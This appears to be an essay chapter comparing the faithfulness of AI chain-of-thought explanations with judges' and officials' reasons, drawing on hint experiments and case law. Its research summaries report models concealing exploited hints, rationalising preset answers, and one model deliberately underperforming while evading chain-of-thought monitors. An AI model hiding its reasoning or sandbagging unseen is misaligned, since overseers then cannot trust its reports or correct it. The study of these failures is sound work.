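Researchers test a language model's explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers'. They plant an influence in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the influence. The first well-known test used position, as the shoppers' study did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in 2023 so that the right answer kept appearing under the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

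In 2025, Anthropic tested two newer *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, by planting hints such as a supposed answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. When training rewarded the models for exploiting such hints, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

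In a few cases, researchers have traced the computation inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but the tracing showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value to fit. The realists thought judges worked in the same order. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson thought people similarly report the method that anyone would expect.

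### One model, five different rates

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the planted-hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, with rates ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the hint was that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation, and it was 79% when the hint was a stolen answer key.

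Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice Anthropic's. The table also includes results from two other tests of the model, one by James Chua and Owain Evans and one by Cornish and Rogers that used logic puzzles.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | How often it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young | 75% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | 95% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | Under 2% |

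Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the model may have changed between tests, and the two teams counted different things as an acknowledgement. When Young scored his own data with a second method, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%. A single figure for the honesty of a model's reasoning therefore means little without the details of the test.

A chain of thought might also acknowledge that the user prefers an answer, and then argue for that answer without connecting the two. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore checks whether the text states a decision to follow the user's preference. Models stated this more often when the preference was explicit, and when it came from the user's message rather than a tool such as a search engine.

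Many people never see the chain of thought. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. The old French Cour de cassation similarly kept its frank debate in the file and gave the public single-sentence decisions.

Newer models may follow planted hints too rarely to be tested well with them. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), GLM-5.3 followed the hints in five of 50 arithmetic problems and DeepSeek's V4 Flash in none. It is good that the hints rarely swayed the answers, but five cases are too few to show how often a model admits being influenced.

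### Without a planted hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in 15 models' answers to 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions with no planted hints. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, typically on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, the explanation was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

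Each argument looks reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when the two are compared, as when two men with identical records get different bail decisions. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself systematically in 13% of the question pairs, DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 0.04% when it wrote out its reasoning at length. Rewording a question may also change which facts a model retrieves, so not every contradiction is a rationalization. But the models showed internal signs of leaning towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

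Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks unreliable in Anthropic's test and almost perfect in the test by Arcuschin's team. The results are compatible because Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin's team counted all pairs of questions and looked only for large, consistent contradictions. A model that always marked down one postcode would pass the Arcuschin test because it would never contradict itself.

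Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for that kind of bias in seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program proposes features that might matter, tests whether each one changes the decisions, and flags any that do but don't appear as a justification in the models' reasoning. It found effects of gender, race, religion and ethnicity that earlier researchers had identified, and new ones such as Spanish fluency and how formally an applicant writes. Some of these could be legitimate grounds for some jobs, but an applicant who isn't told about them can't argue that they are irrelevant to the job she applied for.

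The most recent evidence from a leading developer is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which stated in September that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model, was less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect misconduct, which doesn't require a complete account of the model's reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing.

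OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But future models may write down less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses *looped transformers*, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets the model do more work without writing anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

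### Whether to ask more of machines

If people confabulate too, it may seem unfair to demand more of programs, as John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019. When we ask people to explain a decision, we accept an answer about their beliefs, aims and reasons, and don't ask what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues thought we should generally expect the same kind of explanation from an algorithm. Brożek and colleagues' comparison of programs with opaque human minds leads to a similar conclusion.

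The experiments on people support the premise that human explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't follow that we should trust AI explanations as much as judges'. One could equally decide to trust judges' explanations less, or to check both kinds more carefully.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify asking for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applied their argument to automated transport. After a crash, for example, a driver can say that she didn't see the cyclist, and a court can decide whether she was careless. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, engineers have to find out which part of the system failed, because every other car with the same software may fail in the same way.

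Barez and colleagues give three further reasons for a stricter standard. The first is that other people can check a human's account against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a chain of thought unchecked. This reason is weaker for judges, because nobody cross-examines a judge about her ruling. The second is that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its written reasoning, while people normally get no such training. Judges are a partial exception, since they learn to write in a style that leaves out hunches. The third, which seems the strongest to us, is that we are allowed to inspect and experiment on a program but not to search a person's mind.

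This evidence doesn't settle whether people or models explain themselves less reliably. We can't compare the 13% of swaps that Johansson's participants noticed with the 25% of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned, because spotting a switched photograph and admitting an influence are different tasks. A fair comparison would give people and models the same case. The war crimes appeal comes close. The defendant's character seems to have influenced the federal judges, who didn't mention it, but it had no effect on GPT-4o. With the postcode in the bail case, the program might do worse than the judge.

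The stakes may differ between judges and models even if their error rates are equal. Suppose 100 judges decide 1,000 bail cases each, and ten of them are unknowingly biased against defendants from certain postcodes. Up to 10,000 defendants come before a biased judge. If all 100 judges use one model with the same bias, it affects the recommendations in all 100,000 cases. However, such a consistent bias is also easier to find.

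Models also allow a better remedy, which is to edit the prompt and run it again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that detects odd behaviour in a model and uses this method to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the program changed two misleading names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. The team also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict which edits would change its behaviour.

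For now, the man with the score of 0.62 would learn more from a rerun with a different postcode than from a report on the program's internal activity or the program's own explanation. But a rerun tests only the factors that someone thinks to change, so if nobody tries another postcode, he will never learn that his postcode kept him in jail.

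## When the law asks what actually moved the decision-maker

A man who suspects that he was denied bail because of his address may want a court to find out whether he was. If a judge made the decision, he will probably not succeed, because an appeal court reviews her published reasons and will not question her about her thinking. The law sometimes requires more than a review of the stated reasons when an official, a lawyer or a program made the decision.

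### Questioning the Secretary of Agriculture

Officials have much of the same protection as judges. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Agriculture's order limiting what market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies had fought the limits for years, and the dispute had already reached the Court three times. After one of those rulings went against him, the Secretary criticised it in a letter to the *New York Times*, which the agencies said showed bias. At the trial, their lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the enormous record he had studied and whom he had consulted. They stressed that he had disregarded a memo in the agencies' favour.

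The Court ruled that he should never have had to answer. His task resembled a judge's, and the justices thought that questioning a judge like this would destroy judicial responsibility. They were willing to assume that judges and cabinet officers can decide a case fairly even when they hold strong views. The experiments on judges suggest that assumption was optimistic. A better argument for the rule is that, if Nisbett and Wilson were right about how people explain themselves, a sincere official under cross-examination may describe plausible reasons instead of the ones that moved him.

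The rule also protects bad decisions. An official who acted out of spite is usually safe if he signs findings that the evidence supports, because nobody is allowed to ask whether he relied on those findings.

### Held to the reasons they gave

Officials also have less freedom than judges because a court will not uphold their decisions for reasons they never gave. The leading case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Federal Water Service, which controlled water, gas and electricity companies, was reorganising under the supervision of the Commission, which regulates American financial markets. While the Commission considered its plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. The final plan would have converted these into new shares with a book value of about $1.16 million. The managers had bought openly and at a fair price,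 but the Commission ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established.

The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the Commission knew the dangers from long experience. The Court accepted that the Commission might have based an order on those grounds. But the Commission had not, and its lawyers could not supply the grounds afterwards, so the Court sent the case back.

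Appeal courts, by contrast, uphold a trial judge's correct result even if the judge gave a wrong reason, since sending the case back would usually waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Courts treat agencies differently because Congress had given the Commission, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. A court that supplied the missing policy reason would be making the Commission's choice for it. A court can still supply a missing legal reason, because answering legal questions is its own job.

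Suppose the law requires judges to refuse bail after two unexcused absences, and the bail judge refused it but wrongly relied on the seriousness of the charge. If nobody disputes the absences, an appeal court could uphold her refusal because of them, even if she never considered them. So reasons reconstructed afterwards are often enough to justify a judge's decision, and other judges may supply them.

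The Commission reconsidered the shares and reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and its own experience. In 1947, the US Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that only the explanation had changed, and that the Court was deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem it had never faced before. The majority answered that the Commission's earlier mistake did not entitle the managers to win.

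The commissioners may have thought the matter through again, or they may have wanted the same result and looked for a better argument. The *Chenery* rule permits both, because it requires officials to state their own reasons before a court reviews the decision but not to prove that those reasons moved them.

English courts have a similar rule, and applying it can be very different from searching for the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker. The summary of *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, decided in November 1995, describes an applicant who had moved from Greece and asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply and refused him. In court, the council produced a sworn statement that the true reasons were not those in its decision letter. The officer suggested that the real reason was that the man had accommodation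 available in Greece. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not change its reasons.

The officer may well have been telling the truth about what moved him. But by then the council knew which reason was being challenged, and it had an obvious motive to find another. If authorities could replace their reasons at that stage, a decision letter would be little help to someone deciding whether to sue. Officials can still clarify what they wrote. vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* includes an extract from a later planning case that distinguishes *Ermakov* because the letter in the later case had given a substantially correct reason.

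### The census question

Neither rule directly addresses an official who gives a false reason at the time and sticks to it. The US Supreme Court faced one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said he was responding to the Justice Department's request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. But his own department had gone "to great lengths" to obtain that request from Justice or any other willing agency, according to the ruling, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019).

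The Court sent the decision back. It noted that agencies often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, but in this case the only stated reason seemed contrived. Take Care's *Thoughts on the Chief's Strategy in the Census Case* quotes the Court's rationale that agencies must explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine "genuine justifications". Judicial review would be "an empty ritual" if judges accepted invented ones.

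The case is consistent with *Morgan* because the Court said that judges should rarely review so extensive a record of how an agency reached this kind of decision. The evidence also came largely from the department's actions before the decision, which are harder to reshape than an official's memory of his motives.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. *The Census and the Constitution* (2020) stresses that the government had conceded in the lower court that a pretext would justify sending the decision back, which left the Supreme Court little choice. SCOTUSblog argues that administrative law has long tolerated some pretext and will continue to. It suggests that having to produce a pretext may even improve some decisions, much as judges say that a bad result "won't write". On its reading, the ruling may require only a plausible pretext, in which case a more careful official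 could satisfy the courts with a reason that had not motivated him.

A stated reason can fail because it came too late, because it did not move the decision-maker, or both:

| | Moved the decision-maker | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Given at the time | An ordinary honest decision | The Voting Rights Act, in the census case |
| Given only later | Housing in Greece, by the officer's account | The Commission's experience, as the Court saw the first *Chenery* case |

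Courts rejected the reason in every case except the honest decision.

### Striking jurors

American courts examine motive more directly when lawyers choose a jury. Each side may strike a certain number of prospective jurors without explanation. At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor struck all four Black people in the pool, and an all-white jury convicted Batson. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may not strike jurors because of their race, since this denies the defendant the equal protection of the law. It added that such strikes harm the excluded jurors and public confidence in the courts.

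*Batson* created a procedure with three steps. The defendant first points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the trial judge decides whether the strike was deliberate discrimination. Almost any race-neutral reason satisfies the second step, but a plausible reason that the prosecutor came up with afterwards should fail the third if the judge realises that it wasn't what motivated the strike.

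A prosecutor may strike a juror for a weak reason or on a hunch, so a court reviewing the strike has little to examine except the motive. The strike is unlawful only if that motive is forbidden. A judge, by contrast, needs a lawful ground for refusing bail, so an appeal court can ask whether the ground is good enough.

Judges can test a prosecutor's reason for striking a juror by comparing her with jurors he kept, since they can't rerun jury selection with her race changed. If he says he struck a Black woman because she is a teacher, but he kept a white teacher, his explanation looks doubtful. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court relied on comparisons like this. The Court also said that a prosecutor's stated reason must be judged on its own, even if a court can imagine a better one. So the reason has to be both the one he gave at the time and the one he acted on.

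The procedure is weaker against influences that the prosecutor has not noticed. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as sullen, but not a white juror who behaved the same way. The prosecutor could then give that reason honestly, and a judge checking for lies would find none. In practice, the third step often tests sincerity, and race may still have influenced a sincere prosecutor.

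### A secret score at sentencing

A program's influence on a judge is even harder to determine, because the judge may not know how the program works or how much it swayed her. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts the best-known example. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment from COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's file and an interview to rate the risk of further crimes from one to ten.

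The company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had produced his scores. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sent him to prison for six years.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, and that the score had not determined the result. Horne had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. For future cases, the court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence,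 and the reports they receive must include warnings about the tool's limits, including its secrecy.

Horne's later statement was a claim about which reasons had actually moved him, and nobody could test it. He may have been right, since he had also cited the crime and Loomis's record. But a judge defending his own sentence has a strong incentive to believe he would have passed it anyway. In *Ermakov*, the English court refused to let an authority justify its decision with a later account of its reasons. Horne kept his original reasons but revised how much one of them had mattered.

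The requirement of independent reasons is close to Wasserstrom's test. A judge who was swayed mainly by the score can meet the requirement by citing the defendant's record, even if the record alone would not have led to prison. The company could have rerun COMPAS with different answers to show what raised Loomis's score, but the ruling did not require it to.

### A phone contract in Vienna

European law requires much more information about a decision that a program makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, the person may ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

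In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must include. A phone company had refused a woman, named only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation seemed to describe a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal.

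An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The next court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her personal data, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the firm would also have to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

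In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A plausible but invented account would not satisfy that rule. The right exists mainly so that people can challenge a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached its unfavourable assessment of CK, including why this differed from the score it had sent her.

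The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. CK needs to know which of her data the firm used and how. A firm can't avoid explaining its system by saying that it is complicated. The Court suggested that in a case like hers, it could be enough to say how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

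The technician in the bail case gave this kind of explanation. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal cases, which have their own EU rules, but the same standard is easy to apply. "With a different postcode, you would have scored 0.44 and gone home" would be acceptable, but "Refused because of two missed court dates" would not, because the missed dates did not push his score over the threshold.

The ruling leaves some room for evasion. Suppose the decision would also have been different if the man had been twenty years older. If the firm told him only this, its counterfactual explanation would be true, but he could not act on it. The firm would still have to tell him that it had used his postcode, but not necessarily that the postcode had decided the outcome. The judgment also leaves open whether a firm may explain its system through a simpler model that imitates it. The words "actually applied"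 suggest that the simpler model would at least have to be right about his case.

The Court held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. If a firm says that an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might still not see the formula, but somebody independent of the firm could examine it, which did not happen for Loomis.

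### Courts that use AI

Loomis would probably have had no such right under the GDPR, because a human judge sentenced him. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the regulation's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, so in court it would apply to "robot judges" and not to the tools that courts use. But the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Lawyers might try a similar argument about a judge who almost always follows a score.

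Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was written for decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. It applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. If such a decision seriously affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements.

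The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties, with the first group now starting on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so lawyers may dispute whether the delay applies to it. But Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

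Article 86 doesn't specify whether an explanation must be faithful. Judges may borrow the "actually applied" standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since the two rights have similar wording and the same purpose, but they don't have to. Existing tools show why the choice matters. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of a case. It offers only a general account of how it works and can't explain a particular prediction. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merits and then write reasons for each classification. Those reasons are specific to the case, but the model may not have relied on them.

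Even a faithful account of the program would provide only part of what Article 86 requires. A technician can establish that the man's postcode raised his score to 0.62, but the score's role in the decision also depends on how much it influenced the judge. She might write, and believe, that she considered the score and refused bail because of the missed dates. A court would have to question her about her thinking to find out whether she would have released him without the score, and she might not know.

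## Whether the restraints on judges also work on algorithms

A judge who publishes reasons has to consider appeals, her colleagues and her own later cases. These concerns don't restrain a program, so any restraint on it has to come from the people who build and use it. They can also test it in ways that nobody can test a judge.

### Whether a model keeps to its reasons

Schauer argues that a judge who gives a reason commits herself to every case it covers. A language model normally starts each case with no record of its earlier reasons, so giving a reason doesn't commit it to anything in later cases. Its reasons could still predict its later answers well if they describe something stable about how it decides.

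In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer about a similar person, with and without seeing the explanation. The similar person came from the same dataset and differed from the original person in at most two features.

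The explanations helped for all 18 models, raising the predictors' accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the mistakes predictors made without them, and the worst models' about a ninth. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

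But between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A judge who did this would have to distinguish the two cases, and she could hardly publish an opinion that relied on the victims' sex, the only difference between them. GPT-5.2 saw each question separately, so it didn't have to reconcile its answers. Most misleading explanations were less sinister. When the task was to predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were linked to education and occupation, which are plainly relevant, and not to race or sex.

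The method works only if the predictors use the explanations, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass them. But people seem to benefit from explanations too. Human participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately after reading its explanations.

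### The same question twenty times

Judge James Shull of Virginia decided a child custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models to him. The researchers summarised 500 US appeals on which the judges had split, and asked each of three models 20 times which side should win each case. They used the same wording every time and the settings that should make a model's answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

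These are 2024 models, and the summaries were deliberately written to give both sides equally strong arguments, which probably made the cases closer than they had been in court. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the car accident case, but the researchers had chosen that case because the law settled it. Human judges may be unstable too, but researchers can't test this by giving a judge the same file 20 times, because she would remember it.

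*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) counts predictable and consistent outcomes among the basic requirements of a fair judicial process. If a model would refuse a man bail in 14 runs out of 20, he cannot learn this from the explanation of any single run.

Rewording a question can also change a language model's answer. In an American insurance dispute over whether "landscaping" included installing a trampoline in the ground, Judge Newsom consulted language models about the word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways, such as changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. These slight changes could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers matched ordinary people's only moderately at best.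 An earlier study by Choi, which used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions, also found that models were very sensitive to wording.

Only one of the 15 models, GPT-4, was commercial, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. But when an answer does depend on the wording, the wording is a real reason for the answer that no judgment would mention. A party who noticed this could try different phrasings until one produced the answer it wanted. Judges hear both sides frame the question, and a court could copy this by asking a model the question in several wordings and distrusting any answer that changed.

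### Whether a bad result still "won't write"

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of the answers, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments. In a free-speech case, for instance, the legal test was whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models found that it did when they ruled one way and that it didn't when they ruled the other. The models could give sound legal reasons for either result, which is to be expected in appeals that had divided real judges.

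A better test would ask models to justify legally weak results. Researchers could give a model 100 bail files in which the law plainly requires release, ask it to draft a refusal for each, and count the drafts that include a warning that refusal has no lawful ground. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Existing evidence suggests that many models would produce a plausible draft. Suttle and Lillis's models produced arguments for whichever side they were given, and in the trigonometry example a model wrote a derivation to fit an answer it already had.

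How a model is instructed also matters. A judge must decide every case before her, as Linna and Linna point out, so if she can't justify refusing bail, she has to grant it. A model told to "draft a refusal" has no alternative unless somebody provides one, such as the veto in the two-module design.

Courts could also have other models criticise the draft, as colleagues do on an appeal panel. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, models from three companies agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the courts on only 46% to 54%, which is close to a coin toss. If the models agree because they were trained on similar material, a panel of three is less independent than it appears. They may also have agreed because the summaries of some cases favoured one side.

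### Reasons before the answer

A language model writes text in small pieces, each of which depends on what comes before it. Written reasons can therefore change the model's answer only if they come before it, unless the model gets a chance to revise. This resembles Liu's finding that judges ruled differently when they wrote their reasons first.

But reasoning written before an answer may still have no effect on it. Hong and Roth compared chains of thought with explanations that models wrote after answering, to see which helped others predict a model's answers to related questions. For a weaker predictor, the chains of thought raised accuracy by 30 percentage points and the later explanations raised it by 32. For a stronger one, the gains were 15 and 16 points. The models were old (the newest was Llama 3.3), but the result doesn't support the idea that text written before an answer is a better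 guide to a model's behaviour than text written after it.

Engineers can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning mattered by changing it. Suppose a model writes "he missed two hearings without an excuse" and then refuses bail. If an engineer changes the sentence to "he missed no hearings" and the model still refuses, the step probably made no difference, though the model may instead have picked up the missed hearings again from the case file.

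### Explanations that please the reader

In part of a language model's training, people or other programs grade its outputs, and the training makes highly graded outputs more likely. If the graders reward explanations that sound good, the model may learn to write explanations that are more persuasive but no more accurate.

Suppose a language model in the bail case refuses bail because the man's postcode raised his estimated risk. If it gives that reason, graders score the explanation 3 out of 10 because it sounds unlawful. If it says instead that he missed two court dates, they give it 9. After enough training, the model cites the missed dates, but the postcode still decides the result. Judges also write for readers who can overrule them, but a judge who expects an appeal court to reject her real reason may change her ruling. Rewarding only the explanation doesn't push a model to change its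 decision.

Developers try to protect the chain of thought from this pressure, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks innocent may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought in training. Such a policy can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought in some training of recent OpenAI models. (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning harder to monitor. Hiding the chain of thought from graders also doesn't protect the final explanation, which a defendant would read, from the same pressure.

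A better reward would depend on whether an explanation is true. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, then checked the predictions by making the change. The models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. With this reward, the model in the bail case would score well for saying that another postcode would have changed the result and badly for saying the same of the missed dates. But training models to write open-ended explanations, the kind people usually want, gave mixed results. Gains can also be narrow. The paper cites a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary test questions.

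### Changing one fact

An algorithm can be rerun on a case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. This test doesn't depend on anyone being sincere, though its results can also mislead.

One problem is that inputs often overlap. Suppose the court replaces its model with one that also uses the man's rent, which is closely related to his postcode. He again scores 0.62, and the model still recommends refusal above 0.50. Changing only the postcode gives 0.54 and changing only the rent gives 0.53, so the model still recommends refusal in both cases. Changing both gives 0.45, and it no longer does. A technician who changes one fact at a time would report that neither changed the recommendation, although together they do. Removing the postcode from the model might not help much either, because rent would carry much of the same information.

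Changing one fact about a person can also produce a description of somebody who couldn't exist. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They avoided this by comparing real records, but real people usually differ in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference mattered.

A rerun also shows only what the program would have done if the file had contained a different postcode. The man may want to know what would have happened if he had lived somewhere else. If he had lived near the court instead of in a suburb with no direct bus, he might not have missed the hearings, and the file would have differed in more than its postcode. A rerun cannot show whether the court should treat this as a fault in the model, because that is a question about fairness.

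Rerunning a language model once proves little, because its answer may vary even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose it refuses bail in 12 of 20 runs with the man's real postcode and in 7 of 20 with another. Chance could easily produce that difference of 25 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times and counted a change as having an effect only if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. They also discarded changes that altered several things at once and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character in a story becoming Anna instead of Sarah. A 50-point threshold makes sense for a clean experiment, but a defendant would have good reason to complain about an effect of 20 points.

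### Reasons from the people who build the program

Brożek and colleagues, like others who defend opaque programs, point out that human minds are opaque too. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, thinks this argument misses the point of requiring reasons. The law requires officials to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, and nobody expects those reasons to describe their thoughts accurately. The duty matters because it affects how officials act, and she argues that it can affect the people who design a program in the same way.

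She sees designing a decision program as a kind of rulemaking, because the program will apply the same criteria to everyone. When an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal with its reasoning and data, take comments from the public and answer the main criticisms. A court can then strike the rule down if the agency reasoned illogically or ignored an important factor. People who have to explain a rule they are writing can discover its weaknesses, much as a judge can when drafting an opinion.

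Even if nobody can explain how a model combines its inputs, its designers can explain what they trained it to predict, which data they used and how they tested it. In Strandburg's bail example, a judge may want to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released, but the available data may record arrests for any crime, which is a loose and biased substitute. Designers who had to defend that substitution in public might look for better data. The designers of the invented bail model would have to say why it uses postcodes. If their only reason is a small gain in accuracy, they may find that the justification "won't write", and drop the postcode before the model scores anyone.

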